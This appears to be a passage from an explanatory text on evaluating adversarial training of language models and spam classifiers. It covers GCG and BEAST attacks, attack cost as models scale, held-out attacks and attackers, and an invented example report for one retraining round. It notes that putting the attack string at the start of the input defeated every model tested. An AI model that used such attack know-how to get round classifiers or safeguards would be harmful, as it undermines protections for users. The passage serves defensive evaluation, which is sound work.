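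Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. They needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, though each round took more computation, and attacking them also took more computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation than defending them. This depends on the trend continuing past the sizes they tested, and on attackers not finding a more efficient method than GCG.

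Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. The same attack on movie-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights, but in the spam task it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures robustness by how much computing the attacker needs, reports results consistent with this. It also finds that later stages of training can make a model less robust, and suggests that one reason may be training on a fixed set of preferences that contains few attacks.

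For human attackers, the equivalent measure is time or money, as in Ziegler and colleagues' injury experiment. If each try costs $0.10 and succeeds independently 1% of the time, a success costs $10 on average. If retraining lowers the success rate to 0.25%, the average cost rises to $40.

### Attacks and people held out of training

A developer can keep some attacks out of training and use them only for the final test, as Kang and colleagues did with their six unforeseen attacks.

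Howe and colleagues' results show that the choice of held-out attack matters. Models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added string one token at a time. Training against random strings gave much less protection against GCG. The failure ratio for small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained little.

They also moved the attacker's string, which was at the end of the input in all the training examples. When the string came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. A developer whose only held-out attack was BEAST would have concluded that the training generalised well.

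A tester should hold out all of some people's messages, as Nie and colleagues did with some of their writers, rather than single messages, because one person tends to reuse the same tricks. Results can also vary widely between people. Suppose five held-out attackers make 100 attempts each. Four succeed twice each and the fifth succeeds 42 times. The overall failure ratio is 10%, but without the fifth person it would be 2%. The tester should therefore report each person's result, and have the same people attack both the old and new classifiers without knowing which is which.

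If the developer adjusts the training after a bad result on a held-out attack and then tests against it again, the attack has become part of the cycle. This has partly happened to AutoAttack.

### What to report after one round

To interpret a failure ratio, a reader needs details of the test that produced it. The table shows an invented report on one round of adversarial training for a spam filter. The attacks on both versions of the filter started from the same 1,000 messages, all of which both versions blocked in their original form.

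| Detail | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Up to 50 added words; sender sees only whether a message arrives | Same |
| Source of examples | Fresh search against this version | Fresh search against this version |
| Tries per message | Up to 200 | Up to 200 |
| Total budget | At most 200,000 test messages and two hours of computing | Same |
| Messages that got through | 412 | 187 |
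| Judge error, from 100 successes checked by hand | 6 were no longer spam | 8 were no longer spam |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Messages that got through under a held-out attack, misspelling | 455 | 390 |

Corrected for the judge's errors, the failure ratio falls from about 39% to 17%. Both searches were fresh and had the same budget, so the filter has become harder to fool with added words. If the developer also reports a score on stored examples, that score should have its own row. For a gradient attack, Pintor and colleagues' checks would be worth adding to show that the search worked properly on both versions.

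The improvement on the held-out attack is much smaller, from 45.5% to 39%. Most of what the filter learned is therefore specific to added words, and a spammer who switches to misspelling will succeed almost as often as before. The filter's users also lose one more legitimate message in every thousand.
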